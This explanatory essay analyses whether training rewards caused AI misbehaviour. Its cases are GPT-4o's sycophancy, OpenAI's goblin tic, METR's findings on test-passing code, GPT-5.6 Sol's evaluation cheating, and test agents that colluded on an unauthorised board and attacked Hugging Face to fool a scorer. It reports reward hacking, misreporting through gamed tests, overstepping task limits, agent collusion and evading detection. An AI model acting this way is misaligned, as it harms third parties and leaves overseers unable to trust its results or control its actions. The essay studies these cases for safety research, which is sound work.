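Developers train production models on far more varied tasks than the researchers in those experiments used, and with many rewards at once. When a production model behaves badly, its developer can search the training records for a cause, but claims that feedback caused the behaviour vary in strength. The weakest rest only on the behaviour having appeared after a change in training. A claim is stronger if records show that the reward favoured the behaviour and that the behaviour became more common as training went on. The best evidence would come from comparing two copies trained identically except for the suspected reward. Developers have rarely trained the second copy, and none has published such a comparison for the cases below.

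### How GPT-4o came to flatter its users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's fullest explanation is *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

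OpenAI uses several reward signals in reinforcement learning, based on criteria such as whether a response is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

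A simplified example shows how this can happen even if the primary signal stays the same. Suppose the primary signal gives a plain answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while user ratings average 0.5 for the plain answer and 0.8 for the flattering one. If user ratings make up a quarter of the total reward, the plain answer still scores higher, at 0.65 to 0.575. Now suppose a second change favours flattery just as much and also takes a quarter of the weight, leaving the primary signal with half. The flattering answer then scores higher, at 0.65 to 0.60. A developer who tested each change separately would have found no problem.

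OpenAI's checks before release also missed the problem. Its automatic tests generally gave good results, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. However, in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model, and OpenAI released it based on that result. Such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things. If users rate flattery highly, it will raise both the training reward and the trial result, so the trial was a poor check on the new reward.

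The evidence that the update caused the change is good, since OpenAI saw the behaviour after the release and returned to an earlier version to remove it. The evidence that the thumbs signal in particular caused it is much weaker. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said that each of the changes may have contributed. It did not publish the weights of the signals or the results of training without user ratings. Laboratory studies in which ratings favoured agreement make the explanation plausible, but they can't establish how much the thumbs signal contributed to the change in behaviour.

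In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. A user who is encouraged to quit a job may approve of the advice at once and regret it a month later. Ratings given after a month would be rarer and harder to connect to a particular response, but they would come closer to measuring long-term satisfaction. More frequent feedback can therefore be worse if people have to give it before they know the consequences.

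### Why OpenAI's models kept mentioning goblins

*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) provides better evidence about a stranger habit, ChatGPT's increasing mentions of goblins and gremlins. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar. OpenAI checked for verbal tics and found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The words usually appeared in harmless metaphors, and OpenAI did not find the increases especially alarming.

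Mentions of goblins rose further with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at where they came from. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option, "Nerdy", accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Per response, it mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the rest of ChatGPT. Its instructions asked for playful language, which explained part of the difference.

OpenAI then looked for a reward that might have encouraged the habit. It used its coding agent, Codex, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited.

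That figure is a share of datasets, so it doesn't measure the size of the advantage. Because the comparison was between outputs for the same task, the advantage can't be explained by goblins appearing more often in tasks that earn high scores. But an output with a goblin in it may also be more playful in other ways, and the reward may have favoured those. Replacing "goblin" with an ordinary word in the same outputs and scoring them again would separate the effect of the word from the effect of the other playfulness.

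OpenAI then tracked the habit during training. Mentions grew by nearly the same proportion in outputs with and without the Nerdy instructions, even though the Nerdy reward never applied without them. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from outputs with the instructions to outputs without them.

Developers often reuse a model's outputs as examples in later training, which could then strengthen the habit. If rewarded outputs contain more goblins, so will the examples, and the next model will start with a stronger tendency to mention them. OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in the examples used to train GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It never offered the Nerdy personality with GPT-5.5, yet that model mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

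After OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, one version of GPT-5.4 mentioned creatures less often. This is weak evidence about the reward, because retiring the personality removed the instructions that brought out the habit without retraining the model. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words from the data. GPT-5.5 had started training before these changes, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex telling it to avoid the subject.

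The evidence for causation is stronger here than in the GPT-4o case. OpenAI found a reward that favoured the words and saw them become more common while that reward was in use. Still, another reward that applied to all outputs could have produced the parallel rise. Training a copy without the Nerdy reward would have tested this. Since OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data at the same time, a later decline would not show which measure had worked.

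In the experiments on inoculation prompting, asking for a behaviour during training often kept it from appearing elsewhere. The habit spread despite the Nerdy instructions, perhaps because they called for playfulness but, in the part that OpenAI published, did not mention creatures. OpenAI did not test this explanation.

### Programs that pass tests but need more work

Unit tests are a common source of verifiable rewards, so it matters how much they leave out. In its *Research Update* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, compared test results with the judgement of people who would have to use the code. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent's code passed all the developers' tests in 38% of attempts (±19 percentage points).

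METR's staff reviewed 15 of the agent's submissions and judged that the projects could not have accepted any of them without further work. Four had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems and one did not do its main job correctly. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix a submission that had passed the tests, about a third of the time the original task took. The estimates are rough, and these projects have unusually high standards.

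The agent could not see the tests, so it could not have written special cases for them. METR excluded several attempts in which the agent found the original developers' solution online. The gap between passing the tests and being usable therefore came from ordinary omissions rather than cheating.

In a larger follow-up by METR (2026), four maintainers of three projects judged 296 changes that AI agents had proposed to those projects, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. The agents used five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. To see how strict the maintainers were, METR also gave them human-written changes that the projects had previously accepted, and they accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a rate of 34% would get an adjusted score of 50%.

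After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower in the maintainers' reviews than on the tests. The maintainers most often objected to the quality of the code, but some changes broke other parts of the program or failed to solve the problem. METR had asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. But the agents had only one attempt, while a human developer would normally revise the work after a reviewer's comments.

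Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers often write tests for one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works equally well. This seemed to be rare in METR's study, where maintainers looked at rejected changes for 27 problems and found a valid change for only one of them. But a training reward with this fault would discourage sound programs as well as failing to encourage readable ones.

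METR suggested in 2025 that training with verifiable rewards might make models better at the things automatic checks can score than at the rest of a task. Its results fit this explanation but do not test it, because METR did not compare models trained on different rewards. Another possible explanation is that the models did not know each project's conventions. A simple version of Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument would predict that unmeasured quality falls as test scores rise, but in the 2026 study, the main change from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet was better code quality. Either test-based training does not always reduce quality, or Anthropic was also training for quality in some way.

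### A score that depends on how evaluators count cheating

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to measure its *50% time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated so often that METR (2026) could not settle on an estimate. METR counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task had ruled out. In one case the model used preliminary submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer.

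| How METR counts detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in every row. Counting cheating as failure could underestimate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success treats finding a flaw in a test as equal to doing many hours of work. Excluding those attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval in the middle row is so wide. METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust.

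METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. It did not investigate whether training had caused this, so the result is not evidence about which reward, if any, taught the model to cheat. METR also noted that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

### What the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for

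In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test was ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must exploit a particular weakness in a program and submit a secret text, the "flag", as proof. Most of the agents used an internal research model, which OpenAI described in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% used GPT-5.6 Sol itself.

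OpenAI let two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research examine what the agents had done and written. They found that about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately exchanged messages on a board OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 of them joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

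Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack seemed mainly motivated by a wish to understand how the scorer worked, so that the agents could fool it. Many of the agents believed, often correctly, that their task was impossible to solve in the intended way. They had little need for the answers, because agents on the board had already found a way to produce valid flags without solving the tasks. But they thought the scorer would read the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained by the wrong method. According to Platformer, the scorer did not check those records.

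To examine the motives more closely, Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

| Motive found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the scorer, its code or information about it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Access to shared systems or credentials in general | 66 |
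| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| A request or a division of work among agents | 25 |
| Resetting the program that the agent had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the classifier had to pick a main motive, it chose understanding or reaching the scorer for about 60% of the agents, and finding solutions or records for about 30%. These figures are imprecise, partly because the investigators did not have time to check the classifications in detail. They also thought the two leading motives were often hard to tell apart. For example, an agent might read records of earlier attempts either to find a solution or to learn how the scorer had treated those attempts. The analysis also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and the investigators found that it tended to adopt the perspective of the agents whose reasoning it was reading.

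The agents' instructions stated that only the intended method would count, and many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One agent noted this in its reasoning and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The agents therefore understood the limits OpenAI wanted on the task but usually did not keep to them.

### OpenAI's account of how training contributed

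OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* instead describes the motive as an attempt to cheat by finding the solutions online. It also covers how the behaviour developed in training, which the outside investigators did not examine.

OpenAI searched millions of records from training and testing for similar behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library and could compare its outputs with those of a hidden original. The agent gained access to the original and copied it. In another task, an agent had to create a post with a particular time on a simulated social media site, but the site had no way to set the time. The agent took control of the machine and changed the time. In both tasks, the agent received a positive reward as outcome feedback.

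OpenAI found that cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the research model. In one of those runs, agents also increasingly probed parts of their environment they were not supposed to use. Most of the cheating, such as finding answers on public websites, was much milder than an attack. In the run OpenAI examined, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed about the same, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks this grew out of training in which agents had an official tool for working together and did better when they used it.

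The test conditions made such behaviour more likely. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Agents that could reason for longer were also more likely to use the board. OpenAI had trained its models to persist, which gave them more time to find dishonest solutions to tasks that had no honest one.

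Before this report appeared, Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, suspected that training with verifiable rewards was the key to the incident, which he inferred from a published timeline. OpenAI's findings are better evidence because OpenAI could see which attempts had earned reward. They show that training sometimes reinforced cheating and that cheating increased.

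It is unclear how much of the increase in cheating came from rewarding it. A model that gets better at programming also gets better at finding flaws, so cheating might have risen even if it had seldom been rewarded. OpenAI could use its records to compare tasks where probing the environment had earned reward with similar tasks where it never had. If probing rose equally in both, the cause could be either greater ability or a habit that had spread between tasks. Only training without the rewarded cheating would distinguish these explanations.

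OpenAI called the attack an outlier that required a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistence and messages from other agents. It was unusual, but OpenAI also found cheating, probing and improvised communication during ordinary training, so the tendencies behind the attack were not confined to one test.

The model's behaviour also depended on the setting in which it ran. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and agent software that it uses in its products. Attempts to compromise systems outside the task fell by a factor of more than 100. The model's training was unchanged, so the same learned tendencies can lead to very different behaviour in different settings. OpenAI did not report how much of the drop came from the instructions and how much from the software.

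### Rival explanations of the motive

The two accounts partly overlap. OpenAI also reported that agents tried to deceive the automatic scorer, and Wijk and colleagues found that most of the agents they classified were interested in solutions. The accounts differ on which aim came first, which matters because blocking access to answers would do little to stop an agent that already has a valid flag and wants to know how to get it accepted.

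| Possible aim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Find solutions | 89 of 100 agents showed an interest in solutions or records | Many agents thought their task had no solution, and the board could already produce flags |
| Get past the scorer | 97 of 100 wanted access to the scorer or information about it | Many had no clear idea of how the attack would help |
| Help other agents | Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for others | Only 21 of 100 expressed this when joining |
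| Carry out requests | One agent coordinated many others, and 25 of 100 cited a request or a division of work | Most agents joined without citing either |

An agent's interest in the scorer looks like reward-seeking but could have other causes. The instructions stated the conditions for passing, so an agent that had learned to satisfy any stated condition would also think about how somebody would check it. Many agents tried to pass tasks that they believed were impossible, which is hard to explain if they wanted to do the tasks as intended. Either a wish for a high score or a habit of never giving up could explain these attempts.

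Some agents took risks for others, which is hard to explain if each sought only its own reward. They may have had little to lose. One agent considering such a sacrifice reasoned that its own chance of success might already be close to zero. Other agents described helping as altruistic, and a researcher told the investigators that training had taught agents to collaborate in some cases. Different agents may also have had different aims, since they used two models and had read different messages.

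Researchers could try to separate these explanations by giving agents an impossible task in a sealed environment and credibly telling some of them that nobody would score it. Agents that cared about the score should then lose interest in the scorer, while agents with a general habit of persisting should keep looking for a way to finish. Agents in a third group could each work alone, to show how much other agents' requests and example had mattered.

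### Comparison runs and outside access

Outsiders can't yet check OpenAI's explanation of how the behaviour arose. Wijk and colleagues had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, none about the role of training. They could not run the research model, and OpenAI removed from their report some details of how it had trained and used that model. They did receive over a thousand unredacted records of what agents had done and reasoned. Most of these had small gaps and some seemed to end too early, but Wijk and colleagues could still use them to challenge OpenAI's description of the motive. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to investigate serious incidents, including how training and deployment gave rise to the agents' motives, or at least to review the investigations.

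A comparison would not always require retraining a whole model. A developer could return to a copy saved before the behaviour became common and continue training it twice, once as before and once without the suspected reward. For GPT-4o, this would mean adding the April changes with and without the thumbs signal. For the research model, it would mean repairing or removing the tasks that had rewarded cheating. The developer would need several runs of each kind to allow for chance. It would also have to publish what each reward measured and how much weight it had, so that others could tell whether the result applied to their own systems.

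Even with such comparisons, developers would investigate only the behaviours that somebody had noticed. OpenAI could count mentions of goblins with a word search, but a word search would not find a slight loss of honesty. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly easy to see, and partly credited OpenAI's practice of not training against the model's written reasoning. METR warns that if later models show much less misbehaviour, they may have learned to avoid detection.
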